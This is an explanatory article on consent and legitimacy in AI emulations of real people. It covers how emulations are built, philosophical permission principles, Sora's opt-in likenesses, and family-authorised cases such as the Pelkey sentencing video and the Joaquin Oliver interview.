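# Consent and legitimacy in AI systems that emulate real people

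## What an AI emulation of a person is and how one is built

An AI emulation of a person is a computer system that produces new output as a particular real person would. It may answer questions, write prose or hold a spoken conversation. The person being emulated, called the subject, may be alive or dead. Almost every current emulation uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue its input with likely words. The builder, who may be a company, a researcher or a grieving relative, gives the model material about the subject and instructs it to respond as the subject. People disagree about who may permit an emulation and whether its statements reflect the subject's values or only their manner.

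Names for these emulations vary by field. Philosophers often call them digital duplicates, which *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) describes as simulations of individual minds. In survey research, a digital twin is a language model that receives one participant's data and answers new questions as that participant. A griefbot, or deadbot, emulates a dead person for the bereaved. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) uses "generative ghost" for emulations of the dead and "generative clone" for the broader class. It contrasts ghosts with memorial pages, which hold only what the person produced while alive. An emulation of a woman who died in 2020 can comment on last week's election, and this ability to make new statements makes permission a much bigger problem.

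### Looks, prose and values

An emulation may copy how the subject looks and sounds, how they write, and what they value. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. *Deepfakes and Beyond* (Kozlovski, 2025) retells the case of a couple who sent $750 to a caller after hearing what they took to be the husband's parents at gunpoint. The cloned voices persuaded the couple almost at once, and the call did not depend on what the parents believed. A digital twin, by contrast, picks answers on a questionnaire and has no voice or prose style.

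A person's values are the most ambitious target for emulation. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on one person's data to capture their attitudes, beliefs, values, preferences and personality. It suggests that a system could infer some of these from records of the person's behavior and decisions, though only probabilistically. Hurshman and colleagues are also cautious, writing that emulations can reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology and values. Those signs may not match the values the person actually holds.

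### Gathering the record

To make the steps easier to follow, this section uses an invented person, Joan Pritchard, who taught history at a secondary school for thirty-one years before retiring. A volunteer once interviewed her for two hours for a local oral-history project, and the transcript runs to about 6,500 words. Her sister kept about two hundred letters that Joan wrote to her between 1974 and 2003, perhaps 80,000 words in total. Joan's daughter now has the letters and would like an emulation of her mother.

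For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews averaging 6,491 words. An automated voice interviewer asked each participant for their life story, then about family, neighbourhood, work, the police and politics. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded his voice and 150 personal stories in 2024 so that his family could talk to an emulation of him after his death. According to Kozlovski, the chief technology officer of Eternos, which builds such emulations, told the journalist David Kushner that the company needs about ten hours of a person's stories.

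The material an emulation needs depends on its purpose. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* distinguishes task-specific emulations from relational ones. An emulation that drafts academic prose needs the subject's academic work but not their private messages. One that recreates a relationship needs texts, emails, letters, voice messages and journals, because it has to share memories and make the right sort of joke. Joan's letters to her sister are relational material, but they suit a different relationship from the one her daughter has in mind, because people write things to a sister that they would not say to a child, and vice versa.

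Someone also has to scan and transcribe the source material and choose what to include. Leaving out a cruel letter or a dull decade changes the resulting emulation.

### From record to answer

The simplest method is to put the record in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. Park and colleagues insert the whole transcript, tell the model to imitate the participant, and ask up to four survey questions at a time. A builder can instead write a profile of a page or two. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compares two digital twins of each participant, one prompted with only demographic details and the other also given an interview transcript and psychological scales. This method doesn't change the underlying model, so deleting the file deletes the emulation for practical purposes.

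Prompting conveys facts and stated opinions well. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-pointed summaries, which kept the content but removed the speaker's phrasing, accuracy on survey questions fell by less than one percentage point. Prompting reproduces style less well. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models about 2,100 words of a reviewer's product reviews and asked for a new review in the same style. Most of them did badly. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it had copied sentences and phrases from the samples despite an instruction not to. These models date from last winter and newer ones may do better, but a system can score well on resemblance simply by copying. More samples may not help much either. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to twenty excerpts per author and found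 that results peaked at five. Genre also matters. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models could partly imitate ordinary people's news writing and email but struggled with their blogs and forum posts, which are surely closer to a personal letter.

Retrieval suits records too large or too varied to read in full each time. The builder cuts the letters into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the daughter asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and places them in the prompt. This works well for particulars such as the name of the headmaster or the summer in Wales, but poorly for anything that Joan showed without discussing. Her attitude to authority may come through best in a story about a school bus, which a search for "authority" could easily miss. Retrieval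 can also return an outdated opinion. If she opposed grammar schools in 1976 but supported them by 2001, the software returns whichever letter better matches the wording of the question, unless the builder has set it to favour the later one.

The third method, fine-tuning, continues the model's training on the subject's own text, which shifts its internal settings towards that person's habits. It is by far the strongest method for imitating prose style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short imitations of well-known authors by language models and by writers with graduate training, using readers who chose between them blind. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models worked from a prompt. After a model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, its excerpt had an estimated 74% chance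 of being chosen as more faithful to the author's style. The median cost was $81 per author. The models were compared with human imitators, not with the authors themselves, so the result isn't evidence that a model could pass for the author.

Two features of such experiments limit how far their results apply to Joan. First, the model doesn't learn what the author would want to say. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes training examples that pair a description of an excerpt's content with the excerpt itself, so the model learns to turn content it is given into the author's prose. Second, the experiments used far more text than Joan's letters, which would come to little over 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting, and the costs that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply roughly one to eleven million training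 tokens per author. Within that range, more text made no visible difference.

Builders also fine-tune models on data from people other than the person being emulated. Park and colleagues trained one model on the interviews and survey answers of many participants, then gave it the interview of someone whose data was not in the training set. Such a model learns in training how life stories tend to go with opinions, but it has no information about Joan until her transcript appears in the prompt.

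The voice and face are the last parts to be added. A voice clone learns how a speaker sounds from recordings and can then read any text aloud in that voice. Two hours of interview is far more than current tools need. An avatar adds a face whose lips follow the speech. In a finished system, the daughter's spoken question becomes text, the language model writes a reply, and the clone speaks it. The clone adds nothing to the reply's content, but it may add a good deal to its authority. The right of publicity and the newer statutes mostly address the voice and face. In the emulation of his 92-year-old mother, Kushner noticed separately that the voice ran a bit fast and that the words were not quite hers, but the emulation still made him cry.

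### Why the model fills the gaps

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person. An emulation can still answer questions that its record of the person doesn't cover. A language model estimates which words are likely to come next, given all the text in front of it, and there is always a most likely continuation. The record shifts that estimate when it bears on the question. Otherwise, the estimate depends on what the model learned in its original training, including what retired history teachers of Joan's age tend to think and the tone its developer taught it to adopt. Both kinds of answer have the same voice and sound equally confident.

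Park and colleagues measured how often this happens. For 200 participants and 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, they had a language model check whether each person's interview contained the answer. People had stated the answer outright for 10.5% of the questions. Including answers that a reader could infer with reasonable confidence raised the figure to 41%. By this broader measure, the interviews covered 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes, of which people had answered about 1% outright. So the model lacked clear evidence from the interview for about three in four questions about social and moral attitudes, where an emulation's claim to speak for someone matters most.

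Even the answers counted as "implied" vary in how closely they follow from what participants said. One participant who said "I usually vote in every election" had more or less reported voting in 2016. Another had called themselves very liberal on almost everything, and the checker counted that as implying a view on the death penalty. That inference is sensible, but it relies on what liberals in general think. Joan's case would be harder than these figures suggest, because the survey asks about familiar public issues, while her daughter will want to know whether to sell the house.

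Emulations can also miss a person's style. In a study by Gupta and Ishihara, six models imitating a hundred different reviewers had too little evidence to go on and fell back on their own prose. Each model's imitations clustered together, mostly away from the reviewers' own writing, and a classifier using simple word counts could tell the six models and the humans apart about 87% of the time.

A builder can tell the system to decline questions that the person's record doesn't answer. This makes the emulation more honest but less engaging to talk to, because an emulation limited to the record soon repeats itself. The builder decides how far to let it extrapolate, usually without the subject's involvement.

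### Whose interests are involved

Joan is the subject. Her daughter supplies the data and will also be the user, the person who talks to the emulation. The builder will probably be a company. Third parties also appear in the record without having been asked. The sister's divorce, a colleague's drinking and the troubles of several pupils come up throughout the letters from the 1980s. Interviews gather information about such people by design. The script that Park and colleagues used includes a question about arrests "of loved ones, family members, friends, or themselves."

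These interests can easily conflict. Joan spoke to the oral-history volunteer for an archive, not to advise her family indefinitely. Her daughter may want the emulation to be gentler than the mother in the letters, and a company that charges by subscription has reason to make it so. Terms agreed at the start can prevent some of these conflicts. Three of the researchers behind the interview study have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, but the participants' consent allows their data to be used only for academic research. Users also develop an interest in what happens to an emulation. The influencer Caryn Marjorie authorised CarynAI, an emulation of her that charged fans up to $1 a minute. Kozlovski reports that one fan spent thousands of dollars on it and credited it with helping his post-traumatic stress, so he would have lost something he valued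 if Marjorie had withdrawn it.

Who can object to an emulation depends on whether its subject is living, recently dead or historical. A living subject can correct the emulation, contradict it in public or change their mind and leave it out of date. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) presents LuFlot, a conversational agent based on the writings of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, as a leading example. Floridi is alive, so LuFlot can be compared with him. The recently dead cannot object, but relatives remember them and can say when something sounds wrong. For historical figures, only documents remain. When Kozlovski asked a chatbot of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, what the Holocaust was, it replied with a regretful paragraph about a tragic event and a commitment to ensuring that it never happens again. The reply reads like a well-behaved commercial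 chatbot's. Himmler would hardly have said it, but nobody who knew him was there to object.

### From memorial chatbots to commercial services

Companies were selling talking likenesses of people before language models worked well; one of them, Intellitar, closed in 2012. The idea became widely known through a chatbot of Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran the chatbot company Luka, copied hundreds of their exchanges from the messaging app Telegram, removed a handful that seemed too personal to share, and had engineers train a neural network on his messages. Longreads (2016) describes the material as thousands of lines of text sent to friends and family. One person who tried the bot thought the phrases "are really his", though only a small percentage of its replies reflected Mazurenko's actual words. His mother felt that she was getting to know him better,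 but also spoke of an "illusion that he's here now." Quartz reported that Luka then opened a version to strangers. Kuyda had supplied messages, directed the bot's development and used it, but Mazurenko had no say in it.

Project December, a website by the programmer Jason Rohrer, let anyone do this. It ran on GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, and a user could start with a short description and a sample of the person's speech. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, used it to simulate conversations with his dead fiancée. Such an emulation relies far more on the model and far less on material from the subject than Mazurenko's did. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, instead used a large corpus and a willing subject. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and put the same ten questions to the model and to Dennett.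 Experts on his work could tell his answers from the model's more often than chance, but much less often than the researchers had expected.

By 2025, emulation was a consumer product. HereAfter AI, YOV and Eternos let people prepare versions of themselves for their families. Delphi sells emulations of living people, including one of its co-founder that takes video calls when he is busy. Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?* found that emulation a bit glitchy and repetitive. Griefbots remain the most common form of generative ghost, according to *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026). In November 2025, an app drew a public backlash over an advertisement in which a grandson keeps talking to his grandmother after her death. HereAfter AI, which grew out of James Vlahos's attempt to preserve his dying father's voice, has been offline since August 2026.

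## The view that only the person can give permission

The strictest common view is that nobody may build or run an emulation of a person without that person's agreement. A daughter's wish to hear her mother again does not count as agreement, and neither does a company's lawful access to her mother's letters. Listeners will attribute an emulation's new statements to the subject, so if the subject never agreed, someone else decides what is said in their name.

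People can reasonably object to being emulated even when every statement the emulation makes is harmless. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* focuses on emulations that hold conversations. The user can question the emulation, alter it and return to it repeatedly, while the subject may never find out. The paper calls this "radically non-reciprocal sociality". Suppose a former pupil of Joan Pritchard, the invented history teacher, builds an emulation of her from school newsletters and spends his evenings arguing with it about the Corn Laws. He tells nobody, so Joan loses neither money nor reputation, but she would probably still want to have been asked.

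Privacy, reputation and livelihood add to the case. A relational emulation needs messages that the subject wrote for one reader. A poor emulation misrepresents the subject and misleads anyone who wanted to know what the subject thinks, which the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm count as separate harms. Public Knowledge's *Digital Replicas, Part I* describes companies putting a person's likeness into advertisements and endorsements without asking. The person may not have lost a job, but somebody has profited from them unfairly. The same analysis describes how a small library of cheap, fully authorised replicas could take over a great deal of simple voiceover work. Requiring consent would not protect the voice actors who lose that work, because the people whose voices are in the library gave permission.

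A builder could, without asking anyone, address much of the privacy concern with good security and part of the financial one with a fee. But a subject who had no say has no control, however well the emulation behaves, so the concern about control is the best reason to insist on the subject's own consent.

### Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions

Much of the recent debate starts from a rule that Danaher and Nyholm published in 2024. They call it a minimally viable permissibility principle, after the start-up term "minimally viable product", because they wanted a rule that people with very different moral theories could accept. Danaher's blog post on the paper, *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2024), states that creating and using an emulation is permissible in any context that meets five conditions: the subject has given informed consent to its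 creation and ongoing use, it realises at least some minimal positive value, third parties know what they are dealing with, someone has taken appropriate steps against harm, and there is no reason to think that the occasion requires the real person.

The consent condition is the most detailed. Subjects must know that someone is copying them, who it is, and why. They should be able to try the emulation before anyone else does, and to veto it. Consent must be ongoing, so subjects can withdraw it at any time and the builder must ask again before changing the emulation's form or use. Danaher and Nyholm think the language model of Daniel Dennett met this standard, because Dennett agreed to the model and to the particular uses the researchers proposed. They are less happy with the software industry's habit of having people agree to terms they haven't read.

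They also take up an awkward case: nobody needs permission to throw darts at a picture of the boss, so it is unclear why anyone should need it to make a private emulation of the boss for the same purpose. They reply that a private emulation is hard to keep private, and that building one takes far more personal data than a picture does. Both points are about risk, so they are weaker if the emulation runs on one laptop and draws only on what the boss has published. The objection to the emulation then has to rest on control alone.

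The positive value condition is easy to meet. An emulation of yourself that amuses you at night meets it, but other people must be able to recognise the value, so a fraudster's income doesn't count. The transparency condition requires that people know they are talking to an emulation. A patient who hears of a cancer diagnosis from what seems to be their own doctor will give it a doctor's authority, and Danaher and Nyholm would rather emulations reminded people too often that they are emulations than too rarely. They extend the condition to subjects who might confuse an emulation with themselves, such as someone with dementia.

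The duty to mitigate harm falls by default on whoever has most control over the emulation's effects, who may be the user or the company that hosts it. Danaher and Nyholm expect this to be the hardest condition to meet. A digital duplicate is as easy to copy and share as a music file, so it is harder to contain than a physical one would be.

The last condition concerns occasions that require the person themselves. Someone who sends an emulation every evening to hear about their spouse's day has misunderstood what the spouse wanted, which was that person's own attention. Danaher and Nyholm admit that such expectations vary between cultures and may change. In ancient Rome, for example, paying strangers to mourn at a funeral showed respect.

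### Which of the conditions are necessary

Under the principle, an emulation that meets all five conditions is permissible, but this does not settle whether one that meets only four is. Danaher and Nyholm say this and add that some conditions might be relaxed in some contexts. Fenwick and Jurcys treat the same five as minimum requirements and conclude that where they are not met, "duplication should be avoided". This is a much stronger claim, and it requires a separate argument that each condition is necessary.

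The condition about presence is necessary almost by definition, since sending an emulation is wrong if the occasion morally requires the real person. Mitigation is necessary just as reasonable care is necessary for anything risky. The case for transparency is less clear. In the Dennett experiment, the experts had to guess which answers came from the philosopher, so they couldn't know whether any given answer came from a machine. But they knew that some did, which seems to be enough.

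Consent is the condition that matters for the strict view. Danaher and Nyholm allow exceptions only for emulations of the dead, such as one of a well-known politician made for research. Whether anyone can consent for the dead is a separate problem. So the paper is compatible with the strict view but doesn't establish it, and anyone who holds that view has to argue from control over one's own name.

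Critics have also doubted that the principle is sufficient. Fenwick and Jurcys cite Miyahara and Shimizu (2025), who argue that it overlooks what happens to the value of a rare talent once people can clone it. The voice actors are in a similar position. One could stretch the mitigation condition to cover them, but then the subject's consent would no longer do much to determine whether an emulation is permissible.

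Fenwick and Jurcys want the conditions to be legally enforceable. They would keep personal data inaccessible unless its owner opts in, and give people the right to exclude others from it, license it and profit from it. A person would own any emulation made from their data and could transfer or delete it. Jurcys co-founded a personal-data company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The proposal also assumes that data has one owner, but Joan's letters about her sister's divorce are surely her sister's business too.

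A larger group of experts from several countries met in Singapore on 4 and 5 September 2025 and reached a looser position. *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025) sets out their framework, which has two tiers. The first is harm and proportionality, which covers what damage an emulation could do and whether its purpose justifies the risk. The second is four supporting values, which are information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The relative weight of these values varies between domains such as medicine, education, memorials and entertainment. An emulation that helps to choose a patient's treatment would presumably need firmer permission than one in a museum.

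Nyholm co-wrote the framework, yet permission counts for less in it than in the 2024 principle. It is one of four values, and its weight varies, so other values can outweigh it. Anyone who thinks the subject holds a veto can't accept that without reservation. The group may not have fully agreed either. The preprint's subtitle included "an International Ethical Consensus", while the version that Hurshman and colleagues published in July 2026 has "towards an international consensus".

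### What the subject has to agree to

Suppose Joan is alive and well, and her daughter asks for permission to make an AI emulation of her. "Yes, go ahead" would be a kind answer, but it would leave nearly every question about the emulation unanswered.

Consent depends first on purpose, because people supply material for one reason and others later find new uses for it. Joan, for example, gave her interview to a local archive. In Lehrman v. Lovo, two voice actors allege that a company cloned their voices from recordings they had supplied for "research", and California now refuses to enforce certain replica contracts that lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that impersonate people from their own messages, applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. Sending a message under the norms of a private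 channel does not imply consent to moving it to another setting, where different rules govern who may read it and how long anyone keeps it.

The same idea means that Joan can consent to the use of her own side of the correspondence, but not of what her sister told her in confidence. *Who are you?* describes a system from which the names of third parties were removed, which somewhat reduced what it could recall. The paper also proposes that messaging platforms handle consent, since a platform can notify the other party, honour a refusal for a single conversation and cut off access later. This could work well for chat archives, but no platform can do it for two hundred letters in a box, so someone has to contact the sister directly.

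Joan should also say who may talk to the emulation. She might be frank with her daughter but horrified to find her old pupils using the same system. An emulation that suits one audience can embarrass her in front of another without saying anything false, so a change of audience ought to count as a new use that needs her agreement.

The duration of consent is a difficult problem because ongoing consent requires someone who can withdraw it, and Joan may lose that ability long before she dies. *Non-death loss and GenAI* considers emulations of living people whose minds are failing, made so that a caregiver can talk to the person as they were. It proposes that both the subject and the caregiver consent, with periodic reassessment, and that use be restricted if the subject gave no prior consent and has no valid surrogate. This is sensible, but a surrogate's decision is no longer the subject's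 own. A fixed end date, or an instruction to stop if she can no longer recognise the emulation as a copy, would keep the decision with Joan.

Joan could ask to review what the emulation produces. She could easily try it out for an afternoon before anyone else does, which would catch a voice that sounds wrong or a made-up brother. After that, Joan won't know what the emulation has said for her unless she reads every conversation, and then her daughter can't confide in it. Private conversation has no equivalent of the proofs an author approves before a book is published, so the most Joan can do is choose between reading samples, setting alerts for certain subjects and trusting her daughter.

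### Withdrawal and deletion

Withdrawing consent leaves past statements in place and may not cleanly stop future ones. In *Illusions of Control* (2026), the lawyer Makena Binker Cosen follows consumer services from sign-up to cancellation and finds that they are often most careful about consent at the start. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, requires a live recording of consent from the same person who appears in the footage. Services may then ask for a second permission, to use the material to improve their models in general. A customer who later regrets only the second permission may have to choose between keeping the replica with its training permissions and leaving the service altogether. Both options are poor for someone who has lost their own voice and speaks through a clone.

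The effect of deletion depends on how the builder made the emulation. If the builder only used Joan's letters in prompts, deleting the letters and their backups is enough. If the builder also fine-tuned a separate model on them, that model can be deleted too. Deletion is harder if the builder trained a shared model on her letters. Training spreads each letter's influence across a very large number of numerical settings, which are also shaped by everyone else's text, so deleting any one setting would not remove hers. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without her letters, but that is expensive, and few companies would do it for one customer.

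According to Binker Cosen, a service that offers deletion typically deletes the replica attached to the customer's account, and sometimes the stored inputs. It isn't always clear whether the customer's data still affects other models. Customers have no tools to check, and a customer who sues may need to defeat a motion to dismiss before getting access to the company's internal systems. Joan would do better to refuse general training at the beginning than to rely on reversing it. Her consent form should list the files, the fine-tuned model and the backups separately, and tell her if anything will remain after deletion.

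### Consenting to statements nobody can list

Joan can read the terms of a careful consent form, but the main difficulty remains that neither she nor anyone else knows everything the emulation will say. Binker Cosen points out that a replica may speak on topics its subject never addressed and combine style and content in ways the subject never did. This happens constantly in ordinary use, because even a long interview leaves most moral questions unanswered. If informed consent means knowing what one is agreeing to, perhaps nobody can give it to an open-ended emulation.

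A defender of consent can reply that this requirement is too strict. A patient agrees to surgery without knowing what the surgeon will find. Someone who grants a power of attorney can't foresee every document the attorney will sign. Both understand the kind of thing they are authorising and the limits on it, and the person who granted the power of attorney can revoke it if it goes badly. With clear limits on use and a real right to withdraw, Joan would be in much the same position.

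The reply defeats the claim that such consent is never valid, but it is less successful at showing that limits and withdrawal are enough. An attorney can call the person before doing something unusual and signs as someone acting for her, whereas an emulation of Joan says "I" in her voice and doesn't ordinarily check with her first. Limits also have to be rules that software can apply. If Joan forbade political opinions, her daughter could still ask whether the miners' strike was worth it, which is both a historical and a political question. Withdrawal helps only if the subject finds out about a problem, and by then someone may have sold the house relying on something she never said.

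Consent of this sort comes in degrees. It is strong for an emulation that answers pupils' questions about the Chartists for one school year, since Joan can sample the answers and a mistake would do little harm, but weak for one that advises her family on any subject indefinitely. Danaher and Nyholm suggest treating permissibility as a spectrum instead of a pass or fail, which allows for this difference. A subject may still consent to an open-ended emulation, provided the builder tells her that many of its answers will be guesses.

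### Sora's opt-in likenesses

OpenAI tested limits on permission and the withdrawal of permission with a large public when it released Sora, an app for making short videos, on 30 September 2025. Users could add themselves through a feature called "cameo", later renamed "characters", and let other people put them in videos. The feature reproduced a person's face and voice but didn't predict their opinions, since whoever typed the prompt decided what the likeness did. It is therefore only a partial test for conversational emulations, though the problems of consent are much the same.

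Enrolment in OpenAI's Sora app required a face scan and a check that the person was live, according to TIME (2025). These steps supplied the data for the likeness and confirmed the user's consent. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, said it got past the safeguards within 24 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported at the launch that subjects received a notice when someone used their likeness and could approve the use or delete the video. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) adds that subjects chose who had access, could revoke it at any time and could see even drafts that other people made with their likeness. A stricter setting limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. On paper, these controls cover audience, review and withdrawal better than most consent forms do.

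The limits came late and had gaps. Some days after the launch, 9to5Mac reported that subjects could now write their own restrictions, such as a ban on political commentary or on a particular word. The journalist Katie Notopoulos had opened her likeness to everyone and found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile consisted entirely of such videos, which made it clear to her that this was fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, called the problem seemingly intractable, because it is hard to imagine a filter that could recognise every fetish. Such a video need not break any rule on its own, and this one was objectionable because of the collection it belonged to. Notopoulos had consented to use by strangers, and she was unlikely to have thought of listing pregnancy as a forbidden topic.

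Other subjects accepted not knowing how their likenesses would be used. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul uploaded his for anyone to use, and Scientific American describes videos of him giving make-up tutorials and robbing a 7-Eleven. He jokingly threatened to sue while clumsily putting on make-up, then announced that he was an investor in OpenAI and that the videos had passed a billion views in six days. His consent looks valid, at least to people with media training, because he knew the medium, had money in the company and profited from the attention. Someone less famous, with more to lose from a shoplifting video, would take a different risk by choosing the same setting.

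By March 2026, OpenAI also let users upload photographs of family and friends and make videos from them if they attested that the people shown had agreed. OpenAI applied tighter content rules to these videos than to characters, but it relied on the uploader's word that those people had consented, as it would rely on the daughter's word about Joan.

The safety page describing all this is dated 23 March 2026. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was closing the product to save computing power and concentrate on other work, so the closure is little evidence of whether opt-in likenesses can succeed. The app and website shut on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said that outside developers would lose access on 24 September, and that the company would permanently delete users' data after any final export period.

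That promise leaves open the harder part of deletion, which is removing users' influence on a trained model. OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the technical account of the model, lists material that users provide or generate among the model's training data. That training took place before the app had any cameos, so the account isn't evidence that those likenesses went into the model, but it does mean that deleting accounts and removing users' influence are separate tasks. In October 2026, Yang Liang's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* summarised a report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a film-tools start-up whose founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who had led Sora at OpenAI. The two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. People who opted in agreed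 to let OpenAI hold their likeness, so by Danaher and Nyholm's standard, a new builder with a new purpose would have to ask them again.

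## The view that family or an estate can give permission

A more permissive view is that relatives, or the estate that manages a dead person's property and rights, can give permission in the subject's place. If only the subject could give permission and Joan Pritchard died before anyone asked her, her daughter would have to do without an emulation. Almost everyone who has died so far would also be ruled out, since hardly any of them left instructions.

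Survivors have interests too. Joan's daughter has lost her mother, and the letters are part of her history as well as Joan's. A rule based only on Joan's consent leaves out her daughter, who is still alive and can be helped or hurt. Relatives also tend to know the subject best. Even a long interview leaves most moral attitudes unstated. A daughter who argued with Joan for forty years can fill in some of them and notice when a reply sounds wrong.

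Families already make decisions of this kind for the dead. They choose funeral readings and epitaphs and publish or burn old letters, and estates license songs, films and photographs. It would be odd to trust a daughter to arrange her mother's burial but not to decide whether a chatbot may emulate her mother.

The main weakness of the comparison with funerals and letters is that an emulation keeps producing sentences Joan never wrote. A funeral ends, and a volume of letters contains only what she wrote. A relative who tells doctors what an unconscious patient would want is a closer parallel, but that relative speaks in their own name, not the patient's. An Arizona court recently had to decide how much this difference matters.

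### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the court

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter at a second trial in 2025. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had spent two years listing what she would say at the sentencing. She told Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, that she had not forgiven Horcasitas but could hear her brother forgiving him, so she wrote a script in her brother's voice. Her husband, Tim, and their business partner, Scott Yentzer, turned it into a video within days, using a clip of about four and a half minutes and the photograph from Pelkey's funeral.

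Wales, rather than a language model, chose the words by predicting what her brother would say, and software supplied a face and voice. The video was therefore not strictly an emulation. This makes the case a good test of a family's authority, because nobody could blame the result on a model's guesses.

The video played on 1 May 2025, after ten people had spoken. It opened with a notice that this was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. The recreated Pelkey then thanked his friends and family, told Horcasitas that the two could probably have been friends in another life, and said he believed in forgiveness. The family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, had learned of the video only the night before and was hesitant at first. She told the Associated Press that Arizona victims can give impact statements in any digital format.

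The defence did not object at the hearing. Judge Todd Lang said that he loved the video and that the forgiveness felt genuine. He noted that the family had demanded the maximum sentence, but said of the victim that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." He then imposed the maximum, ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

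The experts Kim consulted were not very concerned. Maura Grossman, who studies AI in litigation, saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because a judge, not a jury, had watched the video. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought statements like this were probably the least objectionable use of AI to create false videos. Horcasitas's lawyer filed notice of an appeal within hours.

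On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had written a script consistent with a statement of his own that was read in court. Before the ruling, Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reported that the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos at sentencings.

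The judges objected that the video presented "the imaginings of the victim's sister" as Pelkey's own thoughts, and so erased the difference between what a family believes and what the victim said. This objection did not require them to find that Wales had misread her brother. Although the video opened with a notice, they wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error." In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, Brown (2026) notes that the court did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video.

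The ruling is about fairness to a man facing prison, and it doesn't stop the family from showing the video at a memorial. But it does imply that a family may be able to permit a likeness of a dead person without being able to make its statements count as that person's own. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge and was prepared to read the same script herself at the new hearing, before the same judge. If she reads it herself, the judge can weigh it as a sister's opinion of her brother.

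The video offered forgiveness, but Horcasitas received the maximum sentence. The appeals court acknowledged that the video played a role in the decision, though the record does not show precisely how. Wales told KYMA that her goal was to humanise her brother (*Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*, 2026). A more vivid and likeable victim may well make a judge harsher, whatever the victim appears to ask for.

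### Joaquin Oliver's interview

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and sixteen other people at his high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. On 4 August 2025, what would have been his 25th birthday, the journalist Jim Acosta published an interview with an emulation of him. Joaquin's parents, Manuel and Patricia Oliver, had authorised and helped to create the emulation. They campaign for gun control and had already used a clone of his voice in calls to members of Congress.

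This time software wrote the emulation's answers to Acosta's questions. According to Manuel Oliver, it drew on general knowledge and on what Joaquin had written, said and posted. When Acosta asked how to reduce gun violence, the emulation recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. Joaquin may well have agreed, but so would many people, and a language model could have produced the same answer without any of his posts.

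Many viewers found the interview disturbing. Some pointed out that Acosta could have interviewed living survivors of school shootings instead. Acosta replied that Joaquin's father, Manuel Oliver, had approached him with the idea. Oliver told critics that the real problem was the shooting of his son, not the AI. He said that Patricia spent hours talking to the emulation and liked to hear it say that it loved her, and he talked about giving it a larger public role. The dispute did not go to court.

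Relatives rarely have a better claim than the Olivers did. Joaquin was a minor when he died, so his parents had been legally responsible for him, and he left no spouse or children with a competing claim. Their claim is strongest for the conversations at home, which concern a mother and the son she lost. In the interview, his name helped persuade strangers to support a policy that his parents were already campaigning for. Seven years had also passed since his death, and not even his parents could know what he would have thought at 25.

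### The King estate and Sora

Nobody had asked Martin Luther King Jr.'s family before his likeness appeared in the AI video app Sora. The app's opt-in rule covered only living people, so users could depict historical figures freely. Some generated videos in which King made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop.

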